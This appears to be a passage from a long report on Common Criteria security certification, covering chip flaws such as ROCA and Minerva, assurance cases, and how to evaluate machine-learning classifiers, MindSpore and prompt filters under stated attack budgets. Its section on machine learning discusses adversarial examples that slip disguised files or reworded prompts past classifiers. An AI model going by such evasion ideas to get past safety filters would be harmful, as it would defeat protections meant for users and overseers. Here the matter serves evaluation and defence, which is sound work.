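The researchers found the flaw in late January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February. According to their disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), they agreed to wait eight months before making it public. In June an Austrian organisation reported the problem to EU governments, but its report named two smart card products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia did not learn that its own cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

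The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) states that the vendors and the international warning systems failed to notify Estonia, and that the necessary information came from the researchers. It puts the number of affected cards at 800,000 and affected chips worldwide at 1 billion or more. Nemec and colleagues had estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

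Smart cards often keep their software in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, so Estonia couldn't repair the faulty library. But its cards also contained other cryptographic libraries, and owners could renew their digital certificates online. The authority wrote that the damage would have been much greater without those other libraries.

### Why the evaluation missed it

Infineon says that the German authority BSI certified the function and that nobody knew of or discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. Ansper and Buldas, who explained the flaw to an Estonian audience, say that certification confirms only that a product performs certain functions as specified, and that Infineon's chip did so.

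Evaluators check whether a product implements its cryptographic algorithms correctly but don't look for weaknesses in the algorithms. The chip's random number generator worked properly. The flaw was in the step between the generator and the algorithms, which used too few of the generator's random numbers.

The evaluators may also have had limited access. Nemec and colleagues report that the library came as machine code without source code, even for certification. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had neither the machine code nor the source code. They studied many keys exported from cards and noticed that dividing them by small primes gave an unusual pattern of remainders.

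A laboratory could have run the same statistics on keys from the chip. It could also have compared Fast Prime with a similar method published by Joye and Paillier, which uses a randomly chosen value where Infineon always used 65537 and doesn't have this flaw. An evaluator at the time would have had to think of looking for the difference, though it seems an obvious thing to ask about in hindsight. The researchers still had to improve on Coppersmith's method before they could turn the pattern into a practical attack.

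Certified government smart cards in Taiwan had failed earlier in a different way. Bernstein and his co-authors recovered 184 secret keys that the cards had generated, and concluded that the cards' random number generators fell far short of the standards they had supposedly met. More careful testing could have caught this fault, because the cards did not do what their certificates claimed. The Infineon chips did what they were supposed to do and were still insecure, so catching ROCA required somebody to question the design.

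### TPM-Fail and Minerva

TPM-Fail and Minerva were flaws in how certified chips created digital signatures. The time a chip took to sign revealed a little about a secret number it had used, and an attacker who timed enough signatures could calculate the private key. Evaluators had less excuse for missing these flaws than for missing ROCA, because the methodology lists attacks that monitor a product among the things to consider.

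TPM-Fail affected a computer security chip from STMicroelectronics. Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which used a separately certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library's security target described two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and disclosed that the fast set had no protection against certain monitoring attacks. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. The documents used in each evaluation described the library accurately, but the finished card was still vulnerable.

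Researchers and journalists pay attention to flaws like these because the products were certified. The cases show that a product certified at a high assurance level can still have a serious flaw, but they don't show how often this happens.

Janovsky and colleagues also show a benefit of certification that the correlations don't measure. Because certification documents are public, people can search them for other products that contain a part found to be faulty. They linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found 119 more that referred to those products. In a similar case involving Google's Titan security key, their search took 15 minutes, while the original researchers had spent between half a day and a day.

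These comparisons favour the new tool, since its developers already knew what to look for. A reference to another certificate also doesn't always mean that one product contains the other. The method could easily have missed the Estonian card, which used a different chip from the products in the Austrian report. A search by chip found more than a hundred certificates but not the Estonian one. To find it, somebody had to realise that the chips shared a library and search for that instead.

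### Security patches and assurance continuity

A certificate covers one version of a product, so owners have to choose between running the certified version and installing a security patch. Assurance continuity is the procedure for extending a certificate to a changed product without repeating the whole evaluation. The vendor describes the changes and their effect on security in an impact analysis report. If the scheme agrees that the changes are minor, it publishes a maintenance update that adds the new version to the certificate. If the changes are major, evaluators have to examine the product again, but they can reuse earlier results.

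For the gateway, correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would clearly be a minor change. Rewriting the code that checks passwords might be a major one, even if it was done to close a serious security hole, so the most important fixes may take the longest to certify.

Janovsky and colleagues looked for certificates where a vulnerability had become public after certification and before a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read them all. Every update contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, but the researchers were troubled by several of them:

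- One vendor had only changed the guidance, so that a vulnerable feature that was off by default would stay off. The flaw apparently remained in the product.
- Another update came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was first certified.
- Several updates stated that the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation and left the reasons to the impact analysis report, which is not public.

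Telling administrators to leave a feature off can be a reasonable temporary measure, and a flaw may really be out of scope. But an owner can't check either decision without the vendor's analysis. The researchers recommend publishing the impact analysis reports and listing every vulnerability the vendor considered. They don't say how many of the 25 updates fixed the flaws, so the examples show what the procedure permits but may not be typical.

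Schemes rarely seem to withdraw certificates because of known flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of these products had a recorded vulnerability. The public records don't include the reasons these certificates ended early.

For software that changes every week, even a fast maintenance procedure would be too slow. Patel describes two alternatives. A scheme could certify the vendor's development process and examine occasional versions, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Under the first, the product's owner would no longer know whether anyone had examined the version in use, while the second might leave most of the product with no assurance. Patel thinks neither is ready for schemes to use.

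### The missing comparison

None of this research compares certified products with similar uncertified ones. The comparison with open-source software looked at the kinds of flaw, not their number. A correlation among certified products can at most suggest that a deeper evaluation is better than a shallow one, and can't show whether a shallow evaluation is better than none.

Newer work hasn't filled the gap. Patel's 2026 survey refers readers to sec-certs for rates. In an interview with Zorz the same year, Bakhtina, a member of the sec-certs team, still relied on the 2024 journal version of the analysis for the share of flaws disclosed after certification.

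A better study might pair each certified gateway with an uncertified one of similar age, size and popularity, then have the same testers spend the same number of days attacking both. This would remove most of the differences in attention and reporting, but better vendors might still be more likely to seek certificates, so the researchers would also need to test the version of each certified product that preceded its evaluation. If the later version had fewer serious flaws, they could check the laboratory's records to see which of the missing flaws the evaluators had found. Vendors would have to release those records, which confidentiality agreements currently keep private.

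## Security targets compared with explicit assurance cases

An assurance case has to include the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor puts part of that reasoning in the security target, the laboratory puts another part in its confidential report, and some of it appears in neither document.

Assurance cases are most common in safety engineering. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, has required contractors to supply a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Security engineers have adopted the idea more slowly.

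### The parts of an assurance case

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, sketch a safety case for a robot that carries parts around a factory. The robot can illustrate each part of an assurance case:

- A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. The main claim is that the robot is adequately safe to operate. A lower claim is that it stops short of a worker in its path.
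- Context sets the conditions and defines the terms. It includes a description of the factory floor, a definition of "adequately safe", and the condition that workers never move faster than 20 miles an hour.
- An argument step connects lower claims or evidence to a higher claim. For example, the robot is safe because it adequately manages every hazard that the engineers identified.
- Evidence supports the lowest claims. Here it includes the results of a safety test.
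- A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. A critic might object that the engineers overlooked a hazard, or that they tested the robot on a dry floor when the real one is often oily.

Authors can present all this as ordinary prose or as a diagram. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is widely used for such diagrams, rectangles contain claims and circles contain evidence. The international standard for the structure of assurance cases (ISO, 2022) has types for claims, context, evidence and inferences, but no separate type for defeaters.

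Most of these parts have a relative in Common Criteria.

| Part of an assurance case | Nearest relative in Common Criteria | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Product description and conformance claims | The vendor need not write one overall claim |
| Context | Assumptions, objectives for the environment, evaluated configuration | Very little |
| Lower claims | Objectives and functional requirements | The requirements normally come from a catalogue |
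| Argument steps | The two rationales | They end at the functional requirements |
| Evidence | Design documents and test results | Most of it is confidential |
| Defeaters | Evaluators' observation reports and vulnerability analysis | The vendor need not list any in the security target |

A threat concerns the product, while a defeater concerns the argument about the product, although the two look similar. For example, "an attacker guesses a password" is a threat to the gateway. "The evaluators tested only one of the gateway's two login pages" is a defeater, because it gives a reader reason to doubt the conclusion even if nobody ever attacks.

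### The gateway as an argument

Suppose the gateway's vendor wants to argue that nobody on the internet can take control of the gateway through remote administration. The context is that the gateway is in a locked room and an administrator has set it up according to the guidance. The argument needs four steps.

| Step | Where the vendor argues for it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The listed threats and policies cover everything that matters | Nowhere | An administrator installs a forged update over a well-protected session |
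| Achieving the objectives deals with those threats and policies | Objectives rationale | An attacker copies a password from an administrator's home computer |
| Meeting the functional requirements achieves the objectives for the gateway | Requirements rationale | A refinement limits FIA_UAU.2 to some users, although O.LOGIN covers every administrator |
| The evaluation results justify believing that the gateway meets the requirements | Only in a short explanation of why the vendor chose these assurance requirements | Nobody tested one of the interfaces that accept commands |

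Recording defeaters is useful even where the vendor has written an argument. In the stolen password example, the vendor's justification was that O.LOGIN keeps out anyone without valid credentials, but an attacker who has copied a password has valid credentials. A good evaluator may notice this, but in an assurance case that records defeaters, the vendor would have to write the objection down and answer it, perhaps by requiring a hardware token as well as a password.

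The step from evaluation results to requirements is harder to judge because so little of it is written down. FIA_UAU.2 covers every user and every action that needs a login. Suppose the gateway has a web page and a command line for administrators, and the vendor claims EAL2. The 2009 edition of Common Criteria, which Graydon and Kelly studied, required the vendor's tests at EAL2 to cover only some of the interfaces to the security functions. The laboratory also runs its own tests, but the vendor doesn't have to argue that the two sets together support a statement about every user and every action.

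The vendor must explain its choice of assurance requirements, but the methodology that accompanied the 2009 edition allowed any explanation that did not obviously contradict the rest of the security target. A vendor could probably have justified EAL2 by writing that it is customary for gateways. Graydon and Kelly objected that this would mislead readers into thinking somebody had judged the assurance appropriate. They acknowledged the opposing view that buyers should decide how much assurance they need because only they know their own risks.

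Aviation regulators don't leave this choice to the author. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compares Common Criteria with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. DO-178C has five levels, and the worst harm a failure could cause determines which one applies. Passenger entertainment software needs far less examination than software that keeps the aircraft in the air.

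Common Criteria treats the list of threats as a starting point that needs no argument. An assurance case can't prove that the list is complete either, but its author would have to claim that it is good enough and give reasons, such as a record of how the team searched for threats, who reviewed the result, and how attackers have broken into similar gateways. A reader who noticed that forged updates were missing could then point to the claim that is wrong. A security target contains no such claim to dispute, because the vendor never said that the list was complete.

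### Redrawing the standard as an argument

A standard that prescribes evidence contains an implicit argument that a product with this evidence deserves confidence. In *Structured Assurance Cases*, Ankrum and Kromholz (2005) made explicit the arguments in three standards: Common Criteria, DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. According to Graydon and Kelly, the results served as a pattern for safety and security arguments. The exercise showed that one form of argument can accommodate standards from very different industries, but it did not test whether the arguments were good.

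Graydon and Kelly applied that test to Common Criteria. They began with the claim that users of the standard would like to make, that a certified product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets. Many people take this for granted. For example, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) states that countermeasures which conform to the standard are sufficient and correct and will minimise the risks.

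Graydon then recorded each document or report the standard requires as evidence, each property that somebody must confirm as a claim, and the standard's stated aims as intermediate claims. Where the text skipped a step, he deliberately left the same gap in the argument, so faults in the standard appear as faults in the argument.

He then criticised the argument piece by piece, looking for vague wording, hidden assumptions, known fallacies, and lines of reasoning that seemed independent but relied on the same evidence. He also looked for kinds of evidence the standard ought to require. His rule was that developers should supply every useful kind of evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the confidence it would add and the risk that remains.

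This produced 173 possible problems. Graydon checked each against the standard and discarded 52, leaving 121. Of these, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague language. Several of the examples bear directly on the step from evaluation results to requirements:

- The vendor tests the product against its functional specification, and an evaluator judges separately whether that specification matches the functional requirements. If either the tests or the judgement is wrong, a defective product could pass. Tests of the whole product against the requirements themselves would provide a second chance to find the defect.
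- From EAL4, the vendor must supply source code from which somebody could build the product. That doesn't prove that the vendor built the product from it. Logs from an automated build would be cheap evidence. Evaluators compare a rebuilt product with the delivered one only at EAL6 and EAL7, where they might overlook subtle differences.
- The vendor must use "well-defined" development tools, such as a programming language with a published standard. A compiler for such a language can still produce incorrect machine code.
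- At the higher levels, tests must reach every subsystem or module of the design, but the standard doesn't require anyone to measure how much of the code the tests execute. Developers of safety-critical software do this routinely, with tools that are easy to obtain.
- One stated aim at EAL6 and EAL7 is "exhaustive" testing, although the standard's own notes explain that the required tests are not exhaustive.

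American protection profiles now prescribe tests for each functional requirement, which largely resolves the objection about testing against a specification. The objections about source code and compilers matter less to vendors who follow these profiles, but only because the profiles usually don't require evaluators to examine the source code.

The count of 121 problems is less informative than the examples. One analyst with no particular security expertise decided what counted as a problem, and Graydon and Kelly knew of no objective way to measure how serious each one was. They also left the companion methodology out of the argument. The standard doesn't define "Moderate" attack potential, for example, but evaluators can find the definition in the methodology. Graydon and Kelly accept that experienced evaluators might apply a flawed text correctly. Still, any reader can check the examples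 against the text. One person found these gaps in a few weeks, after committees had reviewed and revised the standard several times.

### CC-Case

*CC-Case As a Integrated Method of Security Analysis and Assurance*, by Kaneko, Yamamoto and Tanaka, describes a method that combines Common Criteria with assurance cases. The researchers were concerned that poor analysis of a customer's requirements early in a project often causes serious trouble later. In CC-Case, the developer specifies security in the terms of Common Criteria and uses an assurance case to show the customer which threats the assurance covers, so that both can agree on the specification.

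CC-Case has two layers. The logical model sets out the process of analysis as an argument, and the concrete model shows that the developers followed this process for one system. For the gateway, the logical model might contain the claim that the team has considered every interface that accepts commands, and the concrete model would list the web page and the command line under that claim.

Yamamoto, Kaneko and Tanaka also applied the idea to security cases more generally. *A Proposal on Security Case Based on Common Criteria* uses the structure of the standard to divide a case into smaller claims. They point out that even a complete list of threats doesn't satisfy a customer if the countermeasures are insufficient. A security target already has to argue in its two rationales that the countermeasures are sufficient, so the main benefit of their method is that it makes this argument easier to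 follow and extends it to the evidence.

### What a fixed catalogue does better

Persson (2024) notes in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* that the standard makes independent evaluations comparable by giving them a common set of requirements. If two gateways both claim FIA_UAU.2, a requirement from this fixed catalogue, a buyer can see at once whether one vendor has narrowed it. If the vendors instead wrote free-form arguments that their logins were secure, the buyer would have to understand both arguments before comparing the products.

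A catalogue is also easier to teach. An evaluator who has tested FIA_UAU.2 on one gateway knows roughly how to test it on the next, and a vendor can prepare by running the published tests. *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, from IDA, an American research organisation that advises the government, reports that many people have struggled to write a security assurance case because there are few patterns and worked examples to follow. IDA published a pattern based on the case for a real commercial system, which moves assurance cases a little closer to a catalogue.

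A vendor also can't argue its way around a fixed requirement. As Patel puts it, "a missing feature cannot be argued into existence". If a profile requires a device to store audit records and the device has no storage, it fails. If the vendor were free to make its own argument, it could claim that a remote log server makes local storage unnecessary. That might be true, but if it were false, a reviewer would have to be confident enough to reject it.

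Evaluators still have to use judgement when the wording is fixed. Ferreira and colleagues, who also interviewed 18 experts on the two standards, thought there was a lot of room for interpretation in the instruction to determine whether a design is an "accurate and complete instantiation of all security functional requirements". Two evaluators could follow it conscientiously and disagree about the same design.

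### What a free argument does better

A catalogue suits products that resemble those it was written for. Patel describes vendors who claim a profile written for self-contained devices when their product is software that depends on its host computer. Rewriting the security target doesn't help, because the profile's assumptions describe a different kind of product. Someone writing an assurance case could start from the product as it is and argue about the software and its host computer together.

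John Rushby wrote in a 2015 report for SRI, a research institute in California, that standards essentially specify which evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case adds an explicit argument. He argued that this lets authors, in principle, fit the case more closely to a system and adapt it faster to new techniques.

An assurance case can also cover matters that an evaluation leaves out. Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock note in *Arguing Security* that a case may need legal or economic claims, and that the consequences of a breach should influence how strong the evidence must be. If a break-in through the gateway could lead to a large regulatory fine, the company might demand better evidence for the login than for the accuracy of the clock. Graydon and Kelly likewise see an advantage in organising a product's security argument by threat, because reviewers can then spend more time on the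 greatest threats. In a Common Criteria evaluation, one unmet work unit fails the product, whether that unit concerns the login or the clock.

MITRE (2025), which runs research centres for the US government, ranks three ways to support a claim. A bare assertion is the weakest, accumulated tests and analysis are stronger, and a reasoned argument from evidence is the strongest. But an argument deserves that rank only if it is sound, and its form doesn't guarantee that.

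Whoever writes an assurance case knows from the start what it has to conclude, which invites confirmation bias. The gateway's vendor wants to show that remote administration is secure, so it will tend to collect evidence that supports this and give less thought to forged updates. A neat diagram may make the bias worse because weak steps look the same as strong ones. Searching for defeaters is the obvious remedy, but it works best when someone other than the writer does it and has a reason to find them. Common Criteria at least gives that job to an outside laboratory, although the laboratory has an incentive to please the vendor.

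The ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips shows that the benefit of an explicit argument is uncertain. An assurance case for the chip would probably have included the claim that nobody can work out the secret primes. A critic could then have asked whether Infineon's fast method of generating the primes left enough randomness, a question the evaluation did not require anyone to answer. But an author who trusted the method might have cited the working random number generator as evidence, and a reviewer who lacked the relevant mathematics might have accepted that evidence.

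### Whether either form improves reviewers' judgement

There is little evidence on whether reviewers find more mistakes with one form than with the other. In one of the few relevant experiments, Kaneko, Takahashi and colleagues compared CC-Case with ordinary GSN diagrams and with unstructured text. They reported that CC-Case was effective for making requirements visible and checking their validity.

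The result is encouraging, but the method's inventors helped run the test. Also, CC-Case and GSN diagrams both present an argument, so comparing them doesn't show that arguments themselves help people. CC-Case adds a fixed process for analysing threats, which is the part that most resembles Common Criteria. If people did better with CC-Case than with an ordinary GSN diagram, that process may be the reason.

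Graydon and Kelly showed that one careful reader can find gaps in a standard by turning it into an argument. They did not have a second reader spend as many weeks on the plain text, so the time spent may explain some of what they found. Their result also concerns people who write standards, whose job differs from that of an evaluator with a fixed budget for one gateway. Neither study gave evaluators the same product as both a security target and an assurance case.

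### Adding an argument to a security target

A vendor can use both forms. The gateway's vendor could keep the security target as it is and add an argument for the two steps the target lacks. One part would explain how the team looked for threats and why it stopped looking. The other would explain, for each functional requirement, which tests and design reviews are evidence that the gateway meets it, and what could make that evidence misleading. The scheme could still compare the gateway with other products because the functional requirements would keep their standard wording.

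Graydon and Kelly suggest a smaller change with a similar purpose. Vendors could write their explanation of the assurance requirements as a structured argument, and evaluators could criticise it as Graydon criticised the standard. Users who want evidence that the standard doesn't require, such as build logs, could also add it as an extended requirement without waiting for a new edition. Under exact conformance, a single vendor can't add such a requirement, so whoever writes the profile would have to.

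An explicit assurance case adds another document that can go out of date. If consultants write the argument after the engineers have finished, it will have the same weakness as a functional specification that nobody uses. The argument is also less useful to buyers because the evidence is confidential. They could read that a certain test supports a claim but could not see the result.

### Using a certificate as evidence in a larger case

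The owner of a system can also use a certificate as one piece of evidence in a larger case. Suppose a company wants to argue that outsiders can't take control of its office network. One of its lower claims is that the gateway refuses commands from anyone who hasn't logged in, and it cites the gateway's certificate as evidence. The certificate supports this claim only under certain conditions, and the company has to include them in its argument:

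- Version: the gateway runs the certified firmware, or the scheme has extended the certificate to the newer release.
- Configuration: the settings match the guidance for the evaluated configuration, and somebody checks this after every change.
- Boundary: the evaluation covered the login that the company uses. If administrators log in through the company directory, the company needs separate evidence about the directory.
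- Environment: the gateway really is in a locked room that only administrators can enter.
- Attacker: the people who might attack the company are no more capable than those the gateway had to resist. At AVA_VAN.2, it had to resist only attackers with Basic attack potential.

The vendor assumed a locked room (A.ROOM) and nobody tested that assumption, but the company has to treat it as a claim and support it with evidence, such as a list of who holds keys. The company also inherits the vendor's list of threats, so it has to decide whether forged updates or stolen passwords need claims of their own.

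Common Criteria has its own rules for reusing evaluation results when one product contains or depends on another. They cover products that are built in layers, communicate over a network, or are embedded in larger products. The American scheme applies a simpler rule to NIST's algorithm certificates, which must match the product's key size and processor.

The Minerva flaw shows what can happen when developers miss a condition for using a certified product securely. The Athena card's developers apparently used the less protected of a certified library's two sets of functions by mistake. An assurance case for the card that cited the library's certificate should have included the claim that the card uses only the protected functions, and someone would have had to check the code to support that claim.

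## Evaluating products that contain machine learning

Suppose the gateway's vendor adds a malware classifier and wants the next certificate to cover it. The classifier examines every file that arrives from the internet and blocks those it labels malicious. A training program, not a programmer, produced the rule that separates good files from bad. It adjusted millions of numbers, called weights, until the classifier sorted most of a large collection of example files correctly.

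Much of the new security target would be ordinary. The gateway should accept new weights only if the vendor has signed them, let only administrators switch the classifier off, and log every file it blocks. An evaluator can test the first requirement by changing one byte of a signed weights file, trying to install it and checking that the gateway refuses it. These protections matter because an attacker who can replace the weights doesn't need to fool the classifier. The requirement that the classifier recognise malware is harder to evaluate.

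### Where the method strains

Evaluators can't test every input to ordinary software either, such as every wrong password. But the design shows that the gateway compares each password with a stored value, so a few tests and a look at the code give good reason to believe that it refuses all the wrong ones. The classifier's code, by contrast, multiplies and adds numbers, and it would look the same if the weights made it block nothing. An evaluator at EAL4, who reads source code, would therefore learn little from it about which files get through.

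The vendor may also retrain the classifier every week, because criminals keep writing new malware. The certificate doesn't cover the retrained versions, just as it wouldn't cover a patched product. A vendor who corrects a programming error can tell the scheme which lines changed and what depends on them, but retraining may change every weight. The new classifier may catch more malware overall but miss files that the old one caught, and the vendor can discover this only by testing again. Patel lists AI components among the open problems for Common Criteria because the method examines a fixed configuration at one point in time.

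Some failures appear only when somebody searches for them. A classifier may make very few mistakes on files collected from real networks, yet an attacker can often get a malicious file past it by making many small changes and watching how the classifier responds. Researchers call an altered file that gets through an adversarial example. Such files are so rare among ordinary ones that random testing is unlikely to find any.

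### Writing a requirement for the classifier

The functional catalogue has no component for recognising malware with a learned model, so the vendor has to define an extended one. A single missed file would violate the simplest requirement, that the gateway block every malicious file, and an evaluator who searched for such a file would almost certainly find one. Scoring the attack potential wouldn't help the vendor much, because if a layman with free software could disguise a file within a day, the attack would score 0 points and the gateway would fail every vulnerability component.

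The vendor could limit the requirement to 10,000 files on a published list, which would make it easier to meet and let evaluators test the whole claim. But a gateway that only stored a fingerprint of each listed file would pass, and it would be useless against new malware.

Another possibility is to claim an error rate, for example that the gateway blocks at least 99 per cent of malicious files. Evaluators would test this on a random sample. If the classifier missed 1 per cent of files, the chance of seeing no misses among 299 would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. If it blocks all 299, the evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If they want to allow one miss, they need 473 files. They also need a limit on false alarms, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly blocks fewer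 than 1 in 1,000 harmless files, they need to test 2,995 harmless files and see no false alarms.

This result applies only to files like those in the sample, and attackers don't pick their files at random. The vendor therefore has to state an attack budget, meaning what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. The requirement might read:

- An attacker starts with a malicious file that the gateway blocks, does not know the weights, and may submit up to 1,000 altered versions and see each verdict. The attacker gets a working version through for at most 5 per cent of starting files.

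To test it, the laboratory could take 200 malicious files that the vendor has never seen and try to disguise each one within the budget. It would use an isolated computer to run every version that got through and check that it still did harm. If the laboratory succeeded with four files or fewer, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this method of attack works on less than 5 per cent of such files.

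| Requirement | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every malicious file | Search for an exception | The evaluators did not find one |
| Blocks every file on a list | Try them all | The gateway recognises the list |
| Blocks 99 per cent of malicious files | Random sample of at least 299 | The miss rate for similar files that nobody has disguised |
| Resists 1,000 attempts for 95 per cent of files | Attack 200 files within the budget | The success rate of the attacks tried |

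Only the last of these is both testable and relevant to an attacker. But however many files the laboratory samples, a cleverer attack that it didn't try might still succeed with most of the files.

An attack is much easier for someone with a copy of the weights, who can calculate which changes to a file will help fool the classifier instead of having to experiment. The scoring of attack potential already gives points for such knowledge, but a vendor shouldn't rely too much on those points. An attacker may be able to train a similar classifier and practise on that, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

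The laboratory would also have to keep its test files secret, or the vendor could train the classifier on them. A scheme could still publish the test method, so vendors could practice the test with their own files.

A prompt filter, which blocks harmful requests to a language model, could have a requirement of the same form, though the test would be less definite. Evaluators can run a disguised program to see whether it still works, but they have to judge whether a reworded prompt is still a request for the same harmful help. Two laboratories might count different numbers of successes in the same transcripts unless the requirement included marking instructions.

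### What the MindSpore certificates cover

At least one AI product has been through an evaluation with requirements like these. MindSpore is Huawei's open-source framework for building and running machine learning models. The Dutch scheme certified version 1.2 at EAL2+ in April 2022 (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022, *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2*). MindSpore's website called this the first Common Criteria certificate for an AI framework. Version 1.9 followed at EAL4+ in April 2024, and the sec-certs catalogue lists it as expiring on 15 April 2029. In both cases, the plus sign stands for a procedure for handling reported flaws.

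Both certificates cover the same two functions. One generates images with small alterations that make an image-recognition model misclassify them. The other hardens a model against such images by including them in its training. Ordinary training and the use of a finished model are out of scope. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) explains that the evaluation concerns general methods of attack and hardening, not individual models. A company that builds a face-recognition product with MindSpore therefore can't claim its own model is certified.

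The security target follows no protection profile, and Huawei had to invent a class of requirements for artificial intelligence. The component for defences in that class has blanks for the technique, the type of model, what somebody must know about the model, and the accuracy the hardened model must keep. The table shows three of the tests that fill in those blanks. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

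| Images and attack | Ordinary images correct, before and after hardening | Altered images correct, before and after hardening | Altered images correct, needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five steps | 98.7%, 97.9% | 11.5%, 93.9% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 94.9%, 85.6% | 16.0%, 60.4% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10, five steps | 94.9%, 83.5% | 0.0%, 43.6% | 34.8% |

The requirement limits how much the attack may change each input. In the photographs, for instance, the attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Anyone can repeat the test. The table also shows that hardening the model makes it get more of the unaltered photographs wrong.

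The pass marks are less convincing because they are not based on what a buyer needs. Each is 80 per cent of the result that Huawei measured itself, so the test shows only whether a laboratory can roughly reproduce that result. The corresponding objective is "high image classification accuracy" under attack, but a hardened model could misclassify 65 per cent of the altered photographs and still pass. The rationale for connecting the objective to the pass mark consists only of the words "Direct coverage". The test attack also stops after five steps, while a real attacker could continue.

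The evaluators went beyond these tests. According to *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024), they repeated all of Huawei's tests, checked whether MindSpore's altered images also fooled other models, and attacked the hardened models with images made by other frameworks. In six weeks of testing, they found no exploitable vulnerabilities. The model gets more than half of some altered images wrong, but a single error doesn't violate a requirement that permits a certain error rate. Buyers who see "no exploitable vulnerabilities" in a report on a learned component need to know which error rate the vendor claimed.

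The security target also uses assumptions to exclude two of the hardest problems. Developers who use MindSpore must train with trustworthy data, so the evaluators did not have to consider an attacker who tampers with the training examples. Developers must also not retrain the model while it is in use. Brown advises customers to decide for themselves how soon they want a re-assessment, since methods of attack will develop. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to people who probably know less about new attacks than the laboratory does.

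### Evaluating the system around the model

ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, describes a modular protection profile for machine learning systems of any kind. The proposal starts from the whole system, whereas AI security evaluations, according to the abstract, usually concentrate on exploiting the model. It proposes that laboratories instead carry out vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, directed at assets that only AI systems have.

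They take those assets from CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The abstract doesn't list the threats or specify the profile's boundary, beyond treating the AI system as the thing to certify. The threats may resemble those in the draft standard, which covers attackers who manipulate training data, tamper with pre-trained components, craft inputs that cause mistakes, extract confidential information or exploit other flaws in the model.

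For the gateway, a laboratory following this approach might try to install forged weights, alter the vendor's retraining files, or switch off the classifier through a forgotten interface. Evaluators already have the skills for this, and the same methods would work for a malware classifier, a prompt filter or a system that reads X-rays. An attacker will also choose the easiest way in, which for many products is probably a badly protected update server.

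But a gateway could pass all these tests with a classifier that is easy to fool. An attacker can send disguised malware through the normal interface and get it past the classifier without breaking into anything, while the software runs exactly as designed. CEN and CENELEC seem to treat this as a separate problem, because their draft has dedicated clauses on testing with adversarial inputs, resistance to poisoned training data, and acceptance criteria. Testing the whole system is a good foundation for a profile that has to cover many kinds of product, but a profile for malware classifiers would still need an error rate and an attack budget.

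On 3 February 2026, ISO/IEC began project 26160 to address the same gap in the standard itself by extending Common Criteria and its methodology to AI functions. ISO describes the planned document as application notes explaining how assurance requirements and evaluators' work units apply to AI. ISO/IEC is also considering a new class of functional requirements. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage.

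The notes could settle questions that laboratories would otherwise have to answer for themselves, such as how a functional specification should describe a classifier's verdicts. A common class of requirements would also help buyers, because at present another vendor could invent its own class, with different attacks and a different way of setting the pass mark, and nobody could compare its product with MindSpore.

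### How certificates could support the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The act doesn't specify tests for this, but *prEN 18282* is meant to become the European standard for the requirement. If the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will have to presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

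The draft standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. The German standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as a temporary measure, that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the consultation outcome was positive. They would then leave any comments for the next version. If they skip the vote on *prEN 18282*, companies will get the standard sooner, but faults that reviewers noticed during the consultation could remain in the first edition.

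The draft deals only with risks specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. It also lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable while methods are immature, but it makes systems that follow the standard harder to compare.

Certificates offer a second route. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the requirement is covered by a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal. EUCC certificates could in principle qualify. The MindSpore certificates wouldn't, because they come from the Dutch national scheme and cover a developer's toolkit rather than a finished high-risk system.

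The presumption of compliance extends only to what a certificate covers, and this limit matters most for learned components. For software that ranks job applicants, which the act treats as high-risk, an EUCC certificate might cover logins, logs and update signatures. If an applicant can reach the top of the list by hiding a few sentences in a CV, the certificate provides no presumption of compliance for that attack. The company would have to follow the standard for such attacks, produce its own evidence, or have a laboratory test the ranking against a stated attack budget.

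## Drafting a security target for frontier model weights

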